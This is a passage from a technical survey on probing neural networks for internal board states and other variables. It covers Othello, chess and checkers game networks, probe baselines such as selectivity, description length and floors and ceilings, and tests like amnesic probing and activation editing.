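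To test whether the networks used the board, the researchers chose two possible moves from the same position. They ran a network on one move and edited a single layer so that the probe's output matched the board after the other move. If the network used the board encoded in that layer, its output should then resemble its normal output for the other move.

In the eight-layer network, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, although the probes were near their most accurate there. A network with four layers and one head gave similar results. In one-layer networks, the edits had no effect. These comparisons use the average similarity of outputs over 50 games, a rougher measure than counting wrong moves.

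The result for one-layer networks makes sense, because only a linear classifier follows the edited layer. A move is legal only if certain squares hold the right combination of discs, and no weighted sum of the squares can check that. The network must therefore predict most legal moves in another way. The probe may be reading a record of who played on each square, which often matches the disc's current colour. Much of the board can be decoded from these networks, but they apparently don't use that information.

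### Testing chess networks with prompts

All of these Othello networks learned from random games. According to Karvonen, whose chess study is described below, Nanda and colleagues got poor results with their methods on the Othello network trained on human games. There are far more human games to train on in chess than in Othello.

The first tests of board tracking in chess did not use probes. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on human games in a notation that gives each move's starting and ending squares, such as f1b5. They then prompted it with a game cut off after the starting square of the next move. If the prompt ends with f1 and a bishop stands there, the network should predict a square the bishop can reach.

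After training on 200,000 games, the network predicted a legal ending square 97.7% of the time for the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could have moved. With only 15,000 training games, these figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%. The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games, and none of the move sequences appeared in the training data, so the network couldn't have memorised them.

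Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version of the network that they could test on where a piece was. In training, they put the letter of the moving piece before some of the moves. They could then end a prompt with N, for example, and check whether the network predicted a square with a knight that could move. With 200,000 training games, it was right in at least 99.6% of cases. But the extra letters partly labelled the board, so this version had some direct training on the pieces' positions.

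Toshniwal and colleagues preferred prompts because probes take time to train and a complex probe can affect the conclusions. Prompts test the network's own output directly, but they don't show how the network stores the board or let researchers edit it.

### Reading and editing a chessboard

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, added probes and edits. He trained 8-layer and 16-layer networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, more than 100 times as many as Li and colleagues had for their championship network. The input was ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict one character at a time.

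The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and the smaller one's 99.6%. Karvonen checked 100 randomly sampled games and found that by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data. Memorizing games therefore can't explain most of the legal moves.

His linear probes classified each square as one of 13 options: empty, or one of six types of piece belonging to either player. On 10,000 new games, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the larger network and 99.1% for the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75%. At least half of a chessboard is always empty, which inflates overall accuracy, so the results for individual pieces are more informative. The probes' F1 scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 across piece types on the trained networks, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 on the untrained ones.

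Karvonen used relative labels, following Nanda and colleagues, but trained one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes would have done equally well with absolute labels. His results show that linear probes can recover the board state from the network, but not that the network uses the relative encoding.

To test whether the networks used the board that the probes had found, Karvonen picked a piece that a network was about to move and removed it from the activations by subtracting the probe's weights for that piece and square. He did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0% for the larger network and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the smaller one.

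The edits must have done more than stop the networks from moving the missing piece, which was how the unedited networks usually failed. After the edit, only 85.4% of the larger network's moves would have been legal on the original board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto the empty square. For the smaller network, the figure is at least 8.6%. Some of the improvement could still come from merely blocking moves of the missing piece, and the edits also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

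When Karvonen edited only one layer of the smaller network, the fifth layer worked best, with 85.5% legal moves. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, about the same as no edit. This agrees with what Hazineh and colleagues found in Othello. The network uses the board in its middle layers, and by the last layer it is too late to change the predicted move.

### Estimating a player's skill

Karvonen also probed for the players' skill. The game records don't include their ratings, and a network can predict legal moves without estimating how good the players are. But estimating skill helps to predict the next move, because weaker players make mistakes that stronger ones usually avoid. It would not help a network trained on random games.

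The probes classified White's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, as below 1550 or above 2050. They used activations from turns 25 to 35, when there were enough moves to indicate skill. They were right 90.5% of the time for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller one, compared with about 70% for untrained networks. Karvonen had first tried to predict exact ratings, with an average error of 150 points for a trained network and 215 for an untrained one. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, which made the baseline look deceptively good.

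To find out whether the networks used this estimate, he averaged their activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the two averages was a "skill vector", which he added to or subtracted from the activations while the networks played Stockfish at its lowest level. They played 5,000 games in each setting, from either the normal starting position or a position reached by 20 random moves. The table gives their win rates, with draws counted as half a win.

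| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop in win rates is weaker evidence than the rise, because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse, while improving its play by accident is much harder. The gains were largest after random openings, apparently because the network had been predicting a weak player's moves and the skill vector made it predict a stronger player's. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as the work of weak players. A vector taken from the probe itself worked almost as well for the larger network, with a win rate of 42.2% after random openings.

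### Evidence against a causal role in chess

A larger study of chess networks casts doubt on how much they rely on the board that a probe finds in them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks and had each play Black against an opponent that tried to provoke an illegal move. Every network made illegal moves in some games.

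One opponent always chose the legal move that made the board probe least accurate. If the network relied on the board found by the probe, this should have led it to make many illegal moves. This opponent caused an illegal move in 54.1% of games against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67.3%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by the probe plays no causal role in most of their networks.

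However, their probes read the last layer, where edits had almost no effect in Karvonen's smaller network. A probe could misread the board there even if the middle layers represented it correctly. The study is therefore good evidence that the board representation in the last layer doesn't determine the predictions, but it doesn't contradict Karvonen's results from editing earlier layers.

### Weaker evidence from checkers

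Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained similar networks separately on 22,607 human games of checkers and on 16 million random ones. Their linear probes used relative labels for the 32 squares where pieces can stand. For an eight-layer network trained on human games, the best probe classified 86.6% of squares correctly, an average of about four errors per board. The figure for an untrained network was 75.7%.

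The probe scores also didn't track how well the networks had learned the rules. The eight-layer network trained on random games produced very few valid moves, while the network trained on human games almost always produced valid sequences. Yet the best probe score was slightly higher for the network trained on random games, at 87.2%. The probe scored 72.6% on a one-layer network and 76.1% on an untrained copy of it. Joshi and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they describe their measure as only a weak signal that the networks had learned a model of the game.

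## How much a probe score shows: baselines, capacity and floors

The best checkers probes classified about 87% of squares correctly on trained networks, but also about 76% on an untrained one. A probe score therefore means little until we know what else could have produced it. Some of the accuracy may come from the probe, which is itself a trained model, and some from information that is easy to find in the input. Researchers have proposed corrections for both problems, but each has weaknesses.

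### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn to compute a variable from any activations that preserve the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language network called ELMo. They paired the real task with a control task that used the same inputs and the same 45 tags, but assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it kept in every sentence.

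Because the tags stay fixed, a probe can predict them in new sentences, but only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. (If every occurrence of a word had a fresh random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and the control would reveal nothing about memorising.) The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

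A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely raised the real score but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Cutting the layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered the real score by only 0.1 points.

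The choice is harder when the nonlinear probe is clearly more accurate. A nonlinear probe identified the word that each word depends on grammatically with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the simplest probe. But the nonlinear probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its advantage could come either from structure that the simplest probe can't read or from its own greater capacity.

Selectivity also differed between networks with similar probe accuracy. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. This suggests that the probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

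Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising a lot of words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Activations that make each word easy to identify also make its random tag easy to learn. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

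### A control task for Othello

In Othello, the random labels could depend on the latest move. For example, the researchers would decide once, at random, that square D5 counts as "black" whenever the latest move was C4 and as "empty" whenever it was F6. They would do the same for the other moves and squares, drawing the labels at their frequencies on real boards.

This control would be too easy. Othello has only 60 possible moves, and Othello-GPT represents each with a list of 512 numbers. Sixty such lists are almost certain to be linearly independent, so weighted sums of the numbers can assign any labels to the moves. In the early layers, where the latest move should be easy to read, a linear probe could score close to 100% on the control. Even an excellent board probe would then have a selectivity of about zero.

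Labels based on the latest two moves would make a better test. There are 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of moves, and a linear probe with 1,536 weights per square could memorise only some of their labels. A probe with a large hidden layer could memorise more.

A probe could also use the stage of the game as a shortcut, because late boards have more discs than early ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than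 their controls.

Swapping boards between Othello games at the same move number would provide a baseline. A probe trained on the swapped boards could learn only the most common state of each square at that move number, and guessing that state is right 61.8% of the time. Any accuracy above 61.8% from a probe trained on the correct boards must come from information about the particular game.

Neither control would show whether the probe or the network did the computation. If a network stores whether a disc belongs to the player to move and which colour that player is, a probe needs only a few hidden units to compute whether the disc is black. A probe this small could memorise very little, so it would be highly selective even though the network never computes the disc's colour. High selectivity therefore need not mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property, contrary to the survey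 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Hewitt and Liang may have seen this happen. Their nonlinear probe often mistook singular names ending in -s for plural ones, and they suspect the probe was combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort needed to achieve it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending the label for each Othello square takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending it takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.014 bits when *p* is 0.99.

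Bob also needs the probe, so its cost counts too. For activations *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, the total is

description length = bits for the probe − Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Voita and Titov estimate this total in two ways. In the variational code, Alice pays for the precision of each weight, so weights that can be vague without harming the predictions are cheap. In the online code, she never sends the weights. She sends a small first block of labels without a probe, and then both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have arrived. With *K* possible answers, *n* labels and blocks that end at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_S = *n*, the cost is

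*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels. The total is small if the probe becomes accurate after only a few examples.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

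The codes also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. Probes for parts of speech scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word embeddings, but the online code was 192 kilobits long for the trained network and 294 for the random one. The two codes usually agreed. One exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On the second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

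Published Othello results allow a rough comparison, similar to the online code, of how much training data probes need. With relative labels, a linear probe in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reached 99.4% after training on 50,000 games, and Garg reached 98.6% with only about 4,700 positions per square. With absolute labels, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes reached 98.3%, but Garg's reached only 89.2%. Absolute colours therefore seem to take many more examples to learn, although the probes also differed in design and training.

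Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that researchers who measure description length still have to choose a family of probes to train, and that deciding how many bits to assign to a probe's weights is a similar choice. A short description also doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the variable, because the few hidden units a probe needs to turn "mine" into "black" add very few bits.

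### The dispute over simple probes

Selectivity and description length both favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. Let *T* be the variable and *R* the activations, and let *H*(*T*) be the uncertainty about *T* before anyone looks at *R*. The probe's average loss, *H*_q(*T* | *R*), can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, *H*(*T* | *R*). It follows that

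*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations about a variable, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no difference whether the probe reads the variable or learns to compute it.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe reveals something about language but nothing about the network, because the activations normally hold as much information as the input.

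Their experiments also showed that real probes fall short of perfect ones. They compared BERT, a language network whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than the word alone. But in six of eleven languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT than for fastText, because the probes couldn't extract everything from a limited amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. The number of layers in a probe isn't an adequate measure, because a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it has enough units.

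Hewitt and colleagues base their answer on V-information, a measure that Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It allows only probes from a stated family *V*, such as all linear probes:

*H*_V(*T* | *R*) = the lowest average loss that any probe in *V* can reach

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*)

where *H*_V(*T*) is the lowest loss without the activations. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when a network rearranges its input, because a simple probe may then be able to read the variable.

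Choosing *V* is then a hypothesis about how the network stores the variable. For example, weighted sums can read the board from Othello-GPT when the discs are labelled mine and theirs, but not when they are labelled black and white.

It makes sense to test linear probes first because a network's layers start by forming weighted sums, so the next layer can directly use any variable that a linear probe can read. But layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the network could use a variable that only a nonlinear probe can read. Hewitt and colleagues decline to recommend one kind of probe for every purpose. Reporting both kinds, and also running each on an untrained network, shows much more than reporting either kind alone. Li and colleagues did this, which is why their nonlinear result was credible.

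### What the input already gives away

Even a simple probe on a trained network may read information that was already plain in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that random guessing is a poor baseline because it doesn't separate what the network computed from what the input already contained. The paper instead compares trained networks with copies that have random weights. In a test of whether a small language model represents the locations of places, probes did only slightly better on the trained layers than on the random copies. The difference was still about 25 standard deviations by the final layers, so an improvement can be small even when chance can't explain it.

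*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used untrained copies to check a search for meaningful features in three language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the untrained copies averaged between 0.60 and 0.68, and the trained models between 0.76 and 0.84.

An untrained network can pass on its input poorly, which makes it too easy a baseline to beat. In Othello, the best probe on an untrained network got 74.6% of squares right, while a record of who placed each disc is enough to get about 80% right. A probe that scored 78% would beat the untrained-network baseline but do worse than that record.

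Subtracting a baseline's score can also make a network look worse than it is. Suppose a baseline reveals only the left half of an Othello board and a network's activations reveal only the right half. A probe that gets every revealed square right and half of the others right scores 75% on each. The difference is zero, even though the activations reveal the half of the board that the baseline misses.

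Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing to avoid this. They train one probe on the baseline *B* and another on *B* together with the activations *R*:

conditional score = score(*B* and *R*) − score(*B*)

In the example, the two probes score 100% and 75%, so the network gets credit for the 25-point difference. Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, using its word embeddings as the baseline, and found that the second layer's shortfall in grammatical information relative to the first shrank. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the information the second layer seemed to have lost was already available from the word embeddings.

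### Floors, ceilings and the Othello board

Conditional probing has a lower reference point but no upper one. Garg adds a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. His floor is the best score from a restricted set of simple inputs, which researchers should declare before they look at the probe's results. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

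*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with *U* = 0 does no better than the simple inputs, and one with *U* = 1 does as well as the full input allows. *U* can also be negative.

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg's strictest floor uses the move number, the square's position, whether anyone has played there, who did and how long ago. It doesn't simulate flips, so it amounts to a board where discs keep their original colour.

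This floor is surprisingly high. About 46% of squares are empty, and the record of moves identifies nearly all of them. On the other 54%, the floor is right 64% of the time, mostly because many discs still have their first colour or have flipped back to it. Together these give 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.80. Garg tested probes on 1,000 games of random legal moves and obtained these results:

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | *U* |
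|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Linear | 0.80 | 0.745 | −0.30 |
| Absolute | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| Relative | Linear | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.92 |

The values of *U* come from unrounded results, which put the floor for absolute labels at about 0.804. For the nonlinear probe, for example,

*U* = (0.892 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.088 / 0.196 = 0.45

The absolute linear probe does worse than the record of who placed each disc. Like the earlier linear probes with these labels, it identifies empty squares but predicts disc colours little better than chance.

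The absolute nonlinear probe recovers just under half of what the flips add. If it gets every empty square right, its accuracy on occupied squares is (0.892 − 0.46) / 0.54, or about 80%. The same calculation gives about 97% for the relative linear probe, which recovers nearly all of what the flips add. Its score must therefore reflect the flips and not just who placed each disc. Since this probe only computes a weighted sum, the network probably did most of the computation needed to track the flips.

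These values depend on the floor. If the floor uses only the move number and the square's position, it drops from 0.80 to 0.62, and the absolute linear probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of falling below the floor. The nonlinear probe's share rises to 72%. The relative linear probe's share barely changes, from 92% to 96%, so the conclusion about it is the most secure. A floor that estimated some of the flips would be higher than 0.80 and would lower all three shares.

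The floor also depends on the method used to compute it. Garg used the best of several prediction methods, which for this floor was a nonlinear one based on decision trees. This made the comparison unfair to the linear probe with absolute labels. When Garg used linear methods throughout, *U* rose from −0.30 to −0.07. Conditional probing led to the same conclusion: adding the activations to the record of who placed each disc lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 0.1 points for absolute labels and raised it by 18.0 points for relative ones.

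The amount of training data makes an even bigger difference. Garg notes that his probes had less data than the original ones, so their accuracies and values of *U* are lower bounds. With the best scores that Li and colleagues reported, the same formula gives a *U* of about −0.04 for the absolute linear probe (79.6% accuracy) and 0.91 for the nonlinear one (98.3%). The low value of 0.45 therefore reflects the limits of Garg's probe more than those of the network.

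The original scores may be slightly too high because Li and colleagues split their data at random by position and square, which could put positions from the same game in both the training and test data. Garg kept all positions from each game on the same side of the split. His study is a recent single-author preprint, and other researchers have not yet confirmed its figures.

Garg's method gives mixed results for language models. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read places' coordinates from Llama-2, a Meta language model. For places around the world, the spelling of the names alone predicted the coordinates with an *R*² of 0.61, and the probes on the largest model reached 0.91. For places in New York City, the figures were 0.33 and 0.36, a difference within the margin of error. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, so the probes can't show that the model has a map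 of the city.

The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies and then tested them on noisier data, which contained less information about one of the probed statistics. The ceiling for that statistic fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. *U* went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network captured about the same share of the available information. Without the ceiling, the drop in *R*² could be mistaken for a sign that the network no longer represented the statistic well.

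### Floors and ceilings for Atari

Most of AtariARI's variables are visible, so a floor has to measure something different than in Othello. The lowest reasonable floor is the majority guess that Anand and colleagues reported. A stricter one could use the score and clock displays, since the time may help predict where the sprites are. The strictest would be a linear probe on the raw pixels.

The ceiling is the best score any method could get when predicting from the frame. For a sprite's coordinates it should be close to 1, except when the sprite is hidden or off the screen and its byte in memory holds a position the frame doesn't show.

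Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways, and Atari probably has examples of both. One is that the floor rises to the ceiling because the simple inputs are already enough to predict the variable. In Breakout, a linear probe can recover the paddle's position almost perfectly from raw pixels, so a high score on a network's activations shows only that the network kept this information, not that it computed anything.

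The ceiling can also be no higher than the floor because the full input doesn't reveal the variable. AtariARI's encoders see one frame at a time, and a single frame usually can't show whether the ball is moving up or down. A probe for the ball's direction would therefore do badly however good the encoder was.

In AtariARI, the untrained encoder stands in for a floor and the supervised encoder for a ceiling. The untrained encoder shows how much the architecture passes on without learning anything, and the supervised one shows how much the same architecture can make readable when it trains on the labels. With mean F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.82 as the limits, ST-DIM's 0.68 gives

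*U* = (0.68 − 0.44) / (0.82 − 0.44) = 0.63

Normalising can also change the order of the categories. ST-DIM scored higher on the player's sprite (0.58) than on small objects such as balls (0.51). But small objects are much harder to read from the untrained encoder, and ST-DIM's share of the headroom is higher for small objects (0.68) than for the player's sprite (0.54).

The untrained and supervised encoders are imperfect stand-ins for the floor and ceiling. Training can lower an encoder's score below the untrained one's, as it did for most of the agents trained on reward, which makes *U* negative. An encoder can also score higher than the supervised one, as the Tennis agent's features did, so the supervised score isn't a true upper limit. A larger network trained on more labelled frames would give a better estimate of the ceiling.

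### Why a low score doesn't show absence

The inequality that Pimentel and colleagues use gives only a lower bound on how much information the activations contain about a variable. A probe that predicts the variable well on new examples proves that the activations contain information about it, but when a probe predicts badly, the bound is low and the true amount could be anywhere above it.

Someone who tried only linear probes with absolute labels on Othello-GPT might have concluded that the network ignores the flips. More training data can also raise a low score, as the gap between Garg's nonlinear probe and the original one suggests.

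Removing what a probe finds and then probing again leads to the same difficulty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* trained linear probes that were 99.4% accurate, then deleted from the activations the two directions that each probe used to tell its three answers apart. New linear probes scored 33%, which the paper calls no better than random and takes as confirmation that the network has only one representation of the board.

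The result suggests that no second linear copy exists, but the new probes could have missed a nonlinear one. The score is also odd, because always answering "empty" would be right on nearly half the squares. Unless the study gave the three states equal weight, its new probes did worse than that, so they may not have trained properly.

A low score is more informative if the same probe succeeds on a comparable network. AtariARI's linear probes read far more from the supervised encoder than from the agents trained on reward, though both had the same architecture and 256 features. The agents' low scores therefore can't be due to an architecture unable to represent the variables or to probes too weak to read them in any form. They show that a weighted sum couldn't recover the exact values of the memory bytes from most of the agents' features. The agents could still have encoded the same facts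 more coarsely, relative to other objects or in a nonlinear form.

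## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the variable. To test that, researchers can remove the variable from the activations, edit it, or swap in activations from another input, and then check how the output changes. These tests can also mislead.

### Information that a network doesn't need

Ravichander and colleagues, whose sentence networks encoded verb tense even when it couldn't help with their task, found the same for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they selected those in which every sentence had a singular subject. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes on other sentences, which had both singular and plural subjects. The probes were right 78.8% of the time for the first network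 and 79.5% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. For objects, the scores were 75.5% and 76.1%.

Pretrained word embeddings raised these scores, but they don't explain why the two networks' scores were similar. When both networks started with random embeddings, probes for the subject scored 69.1% on the network trained only on singular subjects and 68.5% on the other. The comparison didn't include an untrained network, which might also have preserved some of this information.

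Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the irrelevant variable was pure noise. The network received two strings of a's and b's and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c into half of the strings, at a random place after the first letter. Probes still predicted whether a string contained a c much more accurately than chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but probes were less accurate at detecting the c in them. This fits the argument of Grimm and colleagues that limited capacity encourages a model to discard irrelevant details.

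Even if a probe can read an incidental variable such as the clock from an Atari agent's activations, the agent may never use that variable to choose a move.

### Removing a variable

If a network needs a variable, deleting it from the activations should make the network's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They train a linear probe for the variable and then delete the part of the activations that the probe reads. For a probe with a single list of weights *w*, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

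*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x*)*w*

Now *w* · *x*′ is 0 for every input, so this probe gives the same answer for every input. Another probe might still find the variable in a different direction, so they repeat the procedure until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common answer.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts a word. Deleting anything can do damage, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before any deletion, it was right 94% of the time in this setting.

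| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
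| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but deleting this information slightly improved the predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion (*p* = 0.87), though six is a small sample.

The evidence of use is good for coarse parts of speech, where deleting random directions did far less harm than deleting the ones the probe found. It is weak for grammatical relations, where random deletion was almost as harmful. BERT has only 768 activations per word at this layer, so deleting up to 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the step that predicts the word. This fully restored accuracy for four of the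 properties and nearly did so for fine parts of speech. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the deletion must have removed other information as well.

A drop in performance shows that the later layers used something in the deleted directions. If performance doesn't drop, the later layers didn't need what linear probes could find at that point, but an earlier layer may already have used it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict and deleted information about phrase boundaries from each layer in turn, performance dropped most when they deleted it from the middle layers.

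Later layers can also rebuild a variable after its removal. With the input words visible, Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, and probes on the layers after it scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. An unchanged output could therefore mean that later layers rebuilt the variable.

### When removal deletes the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the probe's weights pick out only the variable. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a setup designed to make that as easy as possible, and the trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

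A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two activations, *z* and *v*, are each +1 or −1 and agree 80% of the time. A probe for *z* finishes training with a weight of 0.8 on *z* and 0.6 on *v*. It classifies *z* perfectly, because the larger weight always decides the sign. Deleting its direction leaves a single number, 0.6*z* − 0.8*v*, with these values:

| *z* | *v* | What remains |
|---|---|---|
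| +1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | −1 | +0.2 |

The four values are all different, so a later nonlinear layer could recover both variables exactly, and stopping here would remove neither. But a new linear probe can still predict *z* with 80% accuracy by answering +1 whenever the number is negative, so the procedure deletes this direction too, which removes both *z* and *v*. If the network had been using only *v*, its predictions would get worse and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it used *z*.

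Random deletion would rarely remove *v* from a large network, so that control wouldn't expose the mistake. Giving the correct values of *z* back to the network would be a better check, because *z* could replace *v* in only 80% of cases, so performance wouldn't fully recover.

### Editing a variable in a chess network

An edit can give stronger evidence than removal because it has to change the output in a particular way, which random damage is unlikely to do. In Othello and chess, the network's moves have to fit the edited board, and in Sokoban the agent has to take the longer route. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports that Zhang also changed the predictions of networks that simulate Atari games by editing along probe directions.

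Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran a much larger test in chess. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, and 99.9% of the moves it recommended were legal. For each test, they took the square the network was most likely to name next and removed the piece there by subtracting a linear probe's weights, as Karvonen had. They then added up the probability the network gave to squares that would form part of a legal move.

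Without an edit, the network put 99.7% of its probability on moves legal on the real board, and 41.0% on moves that would also have been legal without the piece. The edit raised the second figure to 88.8%. Davis and colleagues call this an 88% success rate, but it is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked. Random vectors of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vectors. The size of the edit can't explain the effect, so its direction must matter.

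In one example, after the opening moves e4 and d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited the activations to move Black's d5 pawn back to d7 and the e7 pawn to e5, where it blocks White's pawn. After the edit, the network gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn. The edited board is the position after e4 and e5, one of the most common openings in chess, so the edit may have worked by pushing the activations towards a very familiar game.

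They also tried probes based on sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary (here 12,288 features for 768 activations). Edits with these probes scored about 41%, barely better than no edit. But these probes also recovered the board state much less accurately than ordinary linear probes, which edited the same network successfully, so the low score isn't evidence against the network using the board.

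A failed edit can therefore mean that the network ignores the variable, or that the researchers edited the wrong direction or layer. The size of the edit also matters. Davis and colleagues found that small edits did almost nothing and that very large ones made the network output nonsense, probably because the large edits pushed the activations far from those a real game produces. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* recommends making edits exponentially smaller as the game gets longer, so that the network's moves remain valid.

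### Swapping activations between inputs

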